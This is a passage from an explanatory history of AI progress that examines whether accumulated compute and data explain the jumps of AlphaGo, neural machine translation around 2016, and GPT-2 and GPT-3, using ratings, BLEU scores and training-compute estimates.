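During a game, AlphaGo uses both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

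*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves have equal *Q* and probabilities of 0.40 and 0.04, the search tries the first move nine times before its bonus falls to that of the untried second move (0.40/(1 + 9) = 0.04). The search therefore spends little time on unlikely moves unless the likely ones turn out badly.

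When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two scores for it. One comes from the value network. The other is the result of a single playout, using a much simpler policy that picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The designers trained this simpler policy on 8 million positions from another Go server, Tygem. AlphaGo then uses the average to update *Q* for every move on the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

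AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate humans than with the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play training optimizes for the single best move.

### The hardware study

The designers measured playing strength on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player should win a share of games equal to

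1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 230 points this is 1/(1 + 0.266), or 79%. On KGS, 230 points is about one amateur dan rank.

Silver and colleagues tested how AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware by running it on different machines with two seconds per move. Versions with up to eight GPUs ran on one machine, and larger versions ran on many.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
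| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's rating rose by 987 points from the smallest version to the largest. Adding a second GPU accounted for more than half of the gain (557 points), probably because one GPU was too slow to run two networks for 40 simultaneous search threads. Going from eight GPUs to 280 added 278 points, or about 54 for each doubling. The version that beat Fan Hui had 176 GPUs, but the single machine with eight won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

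The study varied only the hardware on which AlphaGo played. It does not tell us how strong AlphaGo would have been with less training.

### Brundage's hardware-adjusted reading

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that people were giving AlphaGo's method too much of the credit. He pointed out that the usual chart compared Crazy Stone and Zen with versions of AlphaGo that had eight or 176 GPUs. With one GPU, AlphaGo would have been "only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen".

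The ratings give this some support. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was rated 3,140, a gap of 1,211 points. AlphaGo running on one GPU was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, and adding hardware contributed the other 959 points, nearly four fifths of the gap.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort. DeepMind had collected a large set of KGS games and had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program, darkfmcts3. Other programs were improving quickly by adding neural networks. darkfmcts3 had gained two or three dan ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage still thought AlphaGo was impressive and concluded only that people should be slightly less surprised by it.

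The hardware probably mattered less than the one-GPU version's rating suggests. Its lead of 252 Elo points means winning about 81% of games, and it had only two seconds per move when DeepMind rated it, while Crazy Stone and Zen had five.

A more basic difficulty is that the 959 points measure how much AlphaGo gained from extra hardware, and older programs would have gained much less. MoGo scored 58.5% with doubled playouts, which corresponds to about 60 Elo points. If Crazy Stone gained as much from each doubling, moving it from 32 CPUs to 1,202 (5.2 doublings) would add some 310 points and bring it to about 2,240, still 900 short of AlphaGo. This crude estimate leaves out the GPUs, which Crazy Stone had no use for. But it is probably too high, because Bourki and colleagues warn that extra playouts help much less against other opponents than against a copy of the same program. Facebook's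 largest version also had 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo, so having many chips was evidently not enough.

The policy network is further evidence, since it could play without any search at all, and choosing a move then took a few milliseconds. After self-play training, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. Brundage wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed all existing systems, but that goes too far. DeepMind's ratings put the policy network that imitated humans below both commercial programs:

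| Program, with up to five seconds per move | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without playouts | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo's search with neither network | 1,457 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |
| Fuego, another open-source program | 1,148 |

Against Crazy Stone, the policy network alone won only 8% of its games. (It won all its games against Zen, but the margin of error implies that there were only about nine.)

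The table also shows that AlphaGo's search was weak without the networks. On the same 48 CPUs, it was almost 500 points weaker than Crazy Stone, and adding the two networks, with eight GPUs to run them, raised it by 1,433 points. This makes AlphaGo look like an advance that depended on compute, so dividing the credit between the method and the hardware is somewhat arbitrary. The policy network's result does show that AlphaGo's strength did not come only from the hardware it used during games. But that network had been trained for three weeks on 50 GPUs, so training compute could still explain the result.

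### AlphaGo Zero and the value of the game records

In 2016 Brundage noted that nobody could say how much AlphaGo depended on the KGS games until DeepMind tried to train it without them. DeepMind did so in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

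AlphaGo Zero has a single network that gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and doesn't use playouts. Its main change was to make the search part of training. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 steps, which usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The training program then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches provide better examples to learn from.

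After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four of Google's custom chips for neural networks (TPUs) while the older version used 48. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but had started from human games and used some hand-designed features.

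By 2017, a program could reach or pass the level of the best players without human game records, but DeepMind may still have needed them in 2015. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, which added over 600 Elo points in a separate comparison. Combining AlphaGo's two networks into one added about another 600. Earlier programs that learned Go from self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had never got past a weak amateur level.

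AlphaGo Zero also needed a great deal of computing to replace the records. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as in the KGS set, and spent around 0.4 seconds on each move. At 150 moves per game this comes to

4.9 × 10⁶ × 150 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than nine years of searching. To finish in three days, over a thousand searches had to run at the same time. The human games were probably a shortcut that saved the 2015 team much of this work. Go is also unusual in that the rules settle who has won, so a program can produce as many correctly labelled games as its owners can pay for. Nobody could have made labels for ImageNet's photographs this way.

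### Whether the clusters were an idle stock

Before AlphaGo, Google already had large clusters and software, called DistBelief, for training one network on many machines. AlphaGo's designers used DistBelief to train the policy network. The hardware was far more powerful than any Go program had received before DeepMind's project. Even if each of AlphaGo's 176 GPUs was no faster than AlexNet's gaming cards, which had a peak of about 1.6 teraflops each, together they could do about 280 teraflops, compared with 15 teraflops for MoGo's share of the Dutch supercomputer.

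Unlike a gaming card in a shop, Google's machines had other work to do, so Google had to decide that Go was worth 50 GPUs for a month, and then 176 for a match. A student with the same idea could not have committed that much hardware. The budget explanation therefore fits Go better than it fits AlexNet, though a larger budget would not have helped much in 2010, because the method available then gained so little from more computing.

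The versions that followed AlphaGo are harder to reconcile with the overhang model. If the 2015 jump had used up a surplus, progress should have slowed, but DeepMind's ratings rose from 3,144 for the version that played Fan Hui to 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. This gain of 2,041 points in about two years was well above the original lead of 1,211 over Crazy Stone. Ratings from games between related programs may exaggerate the difference, but the hardware needed to play shrank over the same period, from 176 GPUs to four TPUs. Most of the later gain must have come from better methods and more self-play training, neither of which was already available in 2015.

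## Machine translation around 2016: decades of translated text

In September 2016 Google described a neural network that translated several major languages with far fewer errors than its existing system, and began moving Google Translate to the new method. Both systems learned from a *parallel corpus*, a collection of texts paired sentence by sentence with their translations. Translation researchers had been training programs on parallel corpora for about 25 years, so this data had not been idle in the way that gaming chips had. There could still have been an overhang if extra text had stopped improving the older method, or improved it much less than it would have improved a neural network.

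### Where the translated text came from

Much of the translated text came from governments. Canada publishes its parliamentary debates, known as Hansard, in English and French, and researchers at IBM used them around 1990 to build the first modern statistical translation programs. The United Nations publishes documents in six official languages. Philipp Koehn, a translation researcher, turned the proceedings of the European Parliament into a corpus called Europarl. Translators had done this work for legislators and diplomats, so researchers only had to collect the text and match up the sentences. Researchers later gathered more sentence pairs from multilingual websites.

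From 2006, an annual workshop called WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, ran contests and gave entrants shared training data. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used 36 million WMT sentence pairs for English to French and 5 million for English to German. Google's own corpora were 100 to 1,000 times larger for a given language pair.

### Phrase-based translation

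The standard method before 2016 was *phrase-based translation*. *Making sense of neural machine translation* (Forcada, 2017) explains it for professional translators. The program estimates which words in each sentence and its translation correspond, then extracts matching fragments, called phrases, and stores them in a table with scores. To translate "My flight is delayed" into Spanish, it splits the sentence into fragments in many ways, looks up each fragment and joins the translations. It chooses among the candidates using the phrase scores and a *language model*, which estimates how likely a sentence is in Spanish. Training the language model requires no translations, so it can use a much larger amount of ordinary Spanish text.

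The table's weakness is that each phrase is a separate entry, so a thousand examples of "flight is delayed" do not improve the entry for "ferry is delayed", which may not exist. *Statistical Machine Translation* (2017), a textbook chapter by Koehn, gives two reasons to expect more from neural networks: they can share evidence between similar words and take more context into account.

### Encoder, decoder and attention

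A neural translation system represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so whatever the network learns about "flight" also affects how it handles "ferry". One network, the *encoder*, goes through the source sentence word by word, combining each new word with a vector that summarises the words before it. A second network, the *decoder*, produces the translation one word at a time, rather like the word prediction on a phone. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence *X* and the words produced so far. The probability of a whole translation is the product

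P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *X*) = P(*y*₁ | *X*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁, *X*)

Training a neural translation model adjusts all its parameters together to make the human translations in the corpus more probable, whereas a phrase-based program learns its word correspondences and phrase table in separate stages.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, and two colleagues at Google, showed that this could work on a large corpus. The decoder received a single vector for the whole source sentence. They found that feeding in the source sentence backwards markedly improved the results, because its first words were then closer to the first words of the translation. This suggests that the network carried information poorly over long distances.

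Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, since it has the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. Their remedy, *attention*, keeps a vector for every position in the source sentence. Before producing each word, the decoder gives each position *t* a score *s*ₜ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

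*p*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σ exp(*s*)

The decoder then uses the average of the vectors with these weights. Suppose the four words of "My flight is delayed" have scores of 1, 4, 0 and 1 when the decoder is about to produce "vuelo". The weights are then 0.04, 0.89, 0.02 and 0.04, so the decoder works almost entirely from "flight". The network learns to assign these scores as it learns to translate, so nobody has to label which words correspond.

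### Neural systems catch up, 2014 to 2016

Researchers usually measure translation quality with *BLEU*, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of one to four words also occur in a human translation. The 2014 contest's English-to-French test shows how the two methods compared over the next two years:

| System | Year | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best phrase-based system | 2014 | 37.0 |
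| Sutskever's encoder and decoder | 2014 | 34.8 |
| Six-layer networks with special treatment of rare words, several combined | 2015 | 37.5 |
| Google's system, one network | 2016 | 38.95 |
| Google's system, eight networks combined | 2016 | 40.35 |

Sutskever's network got closer to the record, with 36.5, when it had to choose only among 1,000 candidate translations from a phrase-based system. By 2015, neural systems had the best results in both English-to-French and English-to-German translation, according to *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). Forcada reports that in the 2016 contest they came out ahead in both human judgements and automatic scores.

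Neural translation therefore started out behind the old method, drew level in about a year and then pulled ahead. All the neural systems in the table were trained on all or part of the same public collection, so most of the improvement between 2014 and 2016 must have come from better networks and more computing. *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018) notes that researchers had been building neural networks into parts of statistical systems since 2006. This looks more like two years of fast progress than a sudden jump made possible by accumulated data and computing power.

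### Google's 2016 system

Google's network had eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, with attention between them. It split rare words into smaller pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud", so it could translate words it had never seen whole. Training a basic model on the public English-French data took about six days on 96 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-days, compared with eleven for AlexNet on older chips.

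Wu and colleagues wrote that neural systems had previously been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large training sets. One reason was that training on so much text took too long. More data didn't help a neural network until there was enough computing power to train on it.

AlexNet had needed dropout because labelled photographs were scarce, but Google's researchers had so much text that they could train on their own corpora without it. Computing power was scarcer than data for them, even after the network was trained. Google had deliberately invested in custom chips, called TPUs, which made the public translation service practical. Translating 6,003 test sentences took 384 seconds with one TPU, compared with 1,322 seconds on a machine with 88 CPU cores and 3,028 seconds with a GPU.

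To measure quality, people fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

| Translation | Human | Neural | Phrase-based | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
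| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

Wu and colleagues summarised these results as a reduction in translation errors of about 60%, which makes a real improvement sound larger than it was. The raters did not count errors. The percentages in the last column match how much of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators the neural system closed. For Chinese to English this is (4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694), or 60%. The gap to a perfect score of 6 shrank by only 25% for Chinese to English and 49% for English to Spanish. The raters also saw only fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, without their context.

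The researchers ran a similar test with the networks trained on public data. For English to French, the phrase-based system was rated 3.87, the neural one 4.46 and human translations 4.82, so the neural system closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and humans. With at least a hundred times more text, it closed 64%. The comparison is rough, since the public-data test combined eight networks and used different sentences. But it gives no sign that the neural system's advantage kept growing once the corpus was already very large.

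### How much each method gained from more text

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this directly. They took an English-Spanish corpus with 385.7 million English words and trained both kinds of system on all of it, on half, on a quarter and so on down to 1/1,024. These are the BLEU scores they gave for three of the sizes:

| English words in the corpus | Phrase-based | Neural |
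| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words of training text. When trained on the smallest corpus, it produced fluent Spanish but useless translations. It turned "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination, which sounds like something from its training text. When trained on 1/32 of the full corpus, it translated the phrase correctly.

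Phrase-based translation was still improving with more data. Koehn and Knowles note that each doubling of the corpus had typically added a fixed number of BLEU points. In their experiment, the last four doublings added an average of 0.9 points each for the phrase-based system, about two thirds of the neural system's 1.35. At that rate, the phrase-based system would have needed between seven and eight times as much text to reach a BLEU score of 31.1.

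Even that overstates the neural system's advantage, because the phrase-based systems in the table had a language model trained only on the Spanish half of the corpus. When Koehn and Knowles gave the full-sized phrase-based system a language model trained on 2 billion words, its score rose to 30.4, only 0.7 points behind the neural system, which did not use the extra Spanish text. The older method therefore made better use of Spanish-only text, and it left only a modest part of the parallel corpora's value unused.

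The crossover point also varies with the kind of text. In a separate German-to-English test, Koehn and Knowles trained both systems on five specialised corpora. The neural system scored higher on software texts with only 3 million words (42.1 against 39.8) but lower on legal texts with 18 million (31.1 against 34.4). It also scored higher on film subtitles. Software texts and subtitles had the shortest sentences of the five, averaging nine words or fewer, which may have helped. Neural systems also did worse on unfamiliar material. The one trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

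Europarl alone contained more than 15 million words per language by 2005, about ten years before neural systems matched older ones. The delay was partly due to a shortage of computing power. *Traducción automática neural* (Forcada, 2019) describes a very small network that takes about a week to train on 260,000 French-Spanish sentence pairs using a four-core desktop computer, and produces translations barely worth correcting. At that rate, the same training on the 36 million pairs of the English-French corpus would take more than two and a half years. A GPU can make training a hundred times faster or more.

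### The neural translators of 1997

Two Spanish groups built neural translators in 1997. Forcada and Ñeco (1997), in *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, described a network that turned a sentence into an internal representation and unfolded this into a translation. Forcada later pointed out its similarity to the encoder and decoder of 2014. Castano and Casacuberta (1997), in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, wanted a network that could learn directly from sentence pairs, because earlier neural translators had needed a lot of manual work to prepare training data.

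Both groups tested their ideas on very simple tasks. Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal (1997), in *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models*, used Spanish and English sentences about circles, squares and triangles, with a vocabulary of about 30 words. On the hardest version, a neural network with 80,360 connections trained on 3,000 sentence pairs and translated 98.4% of new sentences perfectly. The best rival method, which learned a network of explicit states and transitions, translated 48.7% perfectly. In another test, a neural network trained on 500 examples did about as well as the rival method trained on 5,000.

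In 1997, the neural method needed less data than its competitor, the opposite of what Koehn and Knowles found twenty years later. This was probably because the task was so small that a few hundred examples covered most of it. But Castaño and colleagues reported that their networks took "days and even weeks" to train, compared with minutes for the competitor, so the researchers left out some training sizes. They suggested reducing the time with more compact word representations and new training methods. If 3,000 pairs took one week, a million would have taken more than six years with the same number of passes. Fewer passes might have been enough, but the network would also have had to be much larger to handle a real vocabulary.

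In his 2019 slides, Forcada blames hardware alone for the abandonment of the 1990s work on neural translation. Casacuberta Nolla and Peris Abril (2017), in *Traducción automática neuronal*, credit the eventual success to new network designs and components as well as new processors. Koehn adds in his textbook chapter that nobody trained the early models on enough data for anything beyond toy examples. But Hansard already provided far more text than these networks could have processed, so the experiments used too little data mostly because they lacked computing power.

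The delay in neural translation between 1997 and about 2013 fits the overhang model better than the events of 2014 to 2016 do, though accumulated GPUs mattered more than accumulated translated text. The idea was workable in 1997, but computation was still too expensive. By the time researchers returned to it around 2013, others had already shown how to train large neural networks on GPUs.

### Translation by general language models

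Large language models, which handle translation among many other tasks, have since replaced the neural systems of 2016. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, reports that they first appeared as an alternative in the 2023 contest and made up "essentially all submissions" by November 2025. He also rejects the idea that these models learned to translate without examples.

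## Language models in 2019 and 2020: text from the web

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, but it could also summarise articles and answer questions, though often badly. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters and could pick up many tasks from a few examples.

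AlexNet needed labelled photographs, and translation systems needed sentences paired with human translations. A program that predicts the next word can learn from almost any text, which made much more data available. People had been putting text on the web for over twenty years, and most earlier language models had made little use of it.

### Web pages and scanned books

Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, because he feared that Google's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of archive that only large search engines could build. Training AI was never its main purpose. *Financing Common Crawl* reports that the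 organisation was providing data by October 2011, more than seven years before GPT-2.

Books were harder to get than web text. Google began scanning Harvard's library in 2006, and *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) counts 242 billion tokens in 983,004 public-domain volumes from those scans. That is almost as much text as GPT-3 processed during training, but Harvard didn't release the collection until 2025, so it wasn't available to OpenAI in 2020.

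### Why earlier models used so little text

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, notes that most earlier researchers had trained language models on a single kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. Two standard benchmarks, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, had only 1 to 2 million training tokens each. Researchers compared their models on these fixed collections, so they probably had little reason to train on anything larger.

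Exceptions included the language models inside phrase-based translation programs, which learned from billions of words, and GloVe, a 2014 method for representing words as vectors, which used all of Common Crawl. But these methods learned little more than which words tend to occur together.

Neural networks could get more out of a text, but the recurrent networks of the time were slow to train. Like the encoder in early neural translation, a recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It can't process token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, so most of a GPU's processing units are idle unless the program feeds in many texts at once.

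Google researchers removed this obstacle in 2017 with a design called the *transformer*. Each layer uses attention, the technique from neural translation, to let every position in the text draw directly on all the earlier ones instead of on a running summary. The whole text is known during training, so a GPU can work on every position at the same time, while the program blocks each position from using later tokens. To process 1,024 tokens, its maximum, GPT-2 runs 48 layers in sequence, while a recurrent network would need at least 1,024 sequential steps. In exchange, each GPT-2 layer has to compare about half a million pairs of positions. According to Wikipedia's article *GPT-2*, the transformer's parallelism made it possible to train on larger collections of text.

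### Learning tasks by predicting text

Like the decoder in neural translation, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but it uses only the earlier tokens, without a source sentence. In training, the correct prediction is always the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label the data.

Radford and colleagues argued that a model that predicted text well enough would have to learn other tasks, because ordinary text contains demonstrations of them. One news article they found quoted a Canadian politician in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English. To predict the words after that phrase, a model has to translate. Translating is the same prediction problem scored on only part of the text, so a model that predicted all the text perfectly would also translate perfectly. In their preliminary experiments, though, models learned tasks this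 way much more slowly than through direct training, so the method could work only with a great deal of text and computing power.

### WebText

Radford and colleagues considered using Common Crawl but found much of it unintelligible. They relied instead on the judgement of people on the discussion site Reddit, collecting every page linked from a post with at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval. Reddit's users had done, unpaid, roughly the same work that the ImageNet team paid Mechanical Turk workers to do. The posts yielded 45 million links. After removing duplicates, cleaning the text and leaving out Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, the team had about 8 million documents in a 40-gigabyte collection called WebText.

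OpenAI trained four models on WebText's 40 gigabytes of text. The smallest had 117 million parameters and the largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. All four *underfit* the text, which means they had not yet learned everything they could from it, and their predictions on unseen pages were still improving with more training.

GPT-2 beat the best previous results on seven of eight language-modelling benchmarks without training on any of them. The exception was a benchmark whose designers had shuffled the sentences, which removed any context running from one sentence to the next. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55. This was as good as three of four simple systems trained on over 127,000 examples, but far below the human score of 89. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues concluded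 that its performance without task-specific training was still far from usable in practice.

### GPT-3's training text

WebText was too small for a much larger model, so OpenAI returned to Common Crawl. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe how they filtered 41 monthly collections from 2016 to 2019. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl, and it gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. The program then kept the page with a probability that works out to

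(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

The filter always kept pages with a perfect score. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, and one that scored 0.5 had less than a 3% chance. Even a page that scored zero had one chance in 512, because the designers wanted some text unlike their reference collections. After they also removed near-duplicates, 570 gigabytes remained from the original 45 terabytes of compressed text, or about 1.3%.

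Brown and colleagues added an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and English Wikipedia:

| Source | Share of training | Passes through the source | Tokens available (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| Enlarged WebText | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| First book collection | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Second book collection | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

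Common Crawl made up only 60% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, because the designers sampled the better sources more often. Baack's figure of more than 80% is Common Crawl's share of the tokens collected. The designers stopped training after 300 billion tokens, with more than half of the filtered Common Crawl text unused.

### The increase in training compute

For each token, a transformer needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to adjust its parameters. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, so its training compute was about

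6 × 174.6 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI did not publish a corresponding figure for GPT-2. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, an AI company that several of GPT-3's designers later founded, put the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 250 times. GPT-3 has 113 times as many parameters, so it would have processed about 2.2 times as many tokens. GPT-2 would then have processed about 136 billion. At a typical four bytes per token, WebText has about 10 billion tokens, so GPT-2 would have gone through it about 14 times, which seems plausible given how small WebText is.

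Other language models had already used more computing than GPT-2, as calculations by Brown and colleagues show. (The GPT-2 row is derived from Anthropic's ratio.)

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Large (2018) | 0.36 billion | 250 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | about 136 billion | about 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | 0.36 billion | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
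| T5-11B (2019) | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 was new mainly in its size. It used about ten times as much computing as Google's T5, so the step looks less abrupt than the 250-fold gap within OpenAI's own series suggests. It also processed less text than T5 or RoBERTa. T5 had learned from Common Crawl too. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, found that most of the archive's extracted text was not natural language, and T5's designers cleaned the text with simple rules.

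### What GPT-3 gained from size and examples

T5 and similar models needed *fine-tuning*, a second round of training on thousands of examples of the desired task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and instead put instructions, and usually 10 to 100 examples, into the text it had to continue. They called this *few-shot* learning.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples | Best earlier system |
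| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), % | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA), F1 | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions), % | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |

The GPT-2 column is not strictly comparable, because OpenAI gave GPT-2 a few examples for the factual questions and the translations. The training data also partly explains the translation result. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from WebText but accidentally left about 10 megabytes of French, whereas 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were in other languages. Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best earlier result for French.

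The eight versions of GPT-3, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, allow a cleaner comparison. Each processed 300 billion tokens, so differences between them reflect the number of parameters and the computing that went with it, not extra text. Most scores rose fairly smoothly with size, and the benefit of including examples in the prompt usually rose too. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10. Few-shot learning therefore looks like an advance that depended on compute, and someone who had tried it only on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

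The largest model got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter version got only about half of the two-digit sums right. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. When people tried to distinguish short news articles written by the smallest model from those written by humans, they were right 76% of the time. For the largest model this fell to 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

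GPT-3 remained weak at comparing two pieces of text. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about chance, and rephrasing the question didn't help much. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, all the smaller versions scored at chance (33%), and GPT-3 reached only 40% on the final round. On English exams for high school students, it scored 47%, against 90% for the best fine-tuned system. None of the eight versions of GPT-3 could reliably spell a word backwards.

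Training on web text also makes test scores less reliable, since the test questions may be in the training data. OpenAI tried to remove such questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues rescored GPT-3 on only the questions with no detected overlap, and most results hardly changed. Accuracy on LAMBADA, for example, fell from 86.4% to 86.0%.

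### Predictable loss and unexpected abilities

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI researchers and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents they found, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens of data:

loss ∝ *N*^(−0.076) and loss ∝ *D*^(−0.095)

Doubling the parameters thus lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%, as long as nothing else is in short supply. For 113 times as many parameters, the first formula predicts a 30% lower loss.

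The same work recommended spending most additional computing on larger models. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger and train on only 1.9 times as much text. This helps explain why GPT-3's designers stopped training before they had used all their text. For a 250-fold increase in compute, the formula gives a model 56 times larger and 4.5 times as many tokens, and GPT-3's designers favoured size even more than that. GPT-3 followed the predicted trend over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations.

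Shortly before GPT-3, critics pointed out that doubling the size of the best models had added only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark, and concluded that orders of magnitude more hardware and data were "not the path forward". The writer Gwern Branwen had also expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on Branwen's website. The essay adds that GPT-3's raw benchmark scores gave no reason to expect its creative writing, and that researchers initially paid the model remarkably little attention.

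In the summary of its 2022 research on such models, Anthropic likewise reports that overall performance follows a predictable trend while other properties are quite unpredictable. The loss is an average over billions of tokens, so a formula for it can't be used to predict which skills will improve. Part of the suddenness may also come from how tests are scored. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right independently and with the same probability, raising that probability from 50% to 80% and then 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 13% to 51% and then 86%. The spacing of the model sizes also exaggerates jumps, because the largest GPT-3 model is over 13 times the size of the next largest, while the other neighbouring sizes differ by less than a factor of three.

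### Idle text, newly bought computing

The web text fits the overhang model well. People had written it for their own reasons, Common Crawl had been distributing it for years, and recurrent networks had benefited little from it. Baack notes that the transformer created a new demand for large amounts of varied text.

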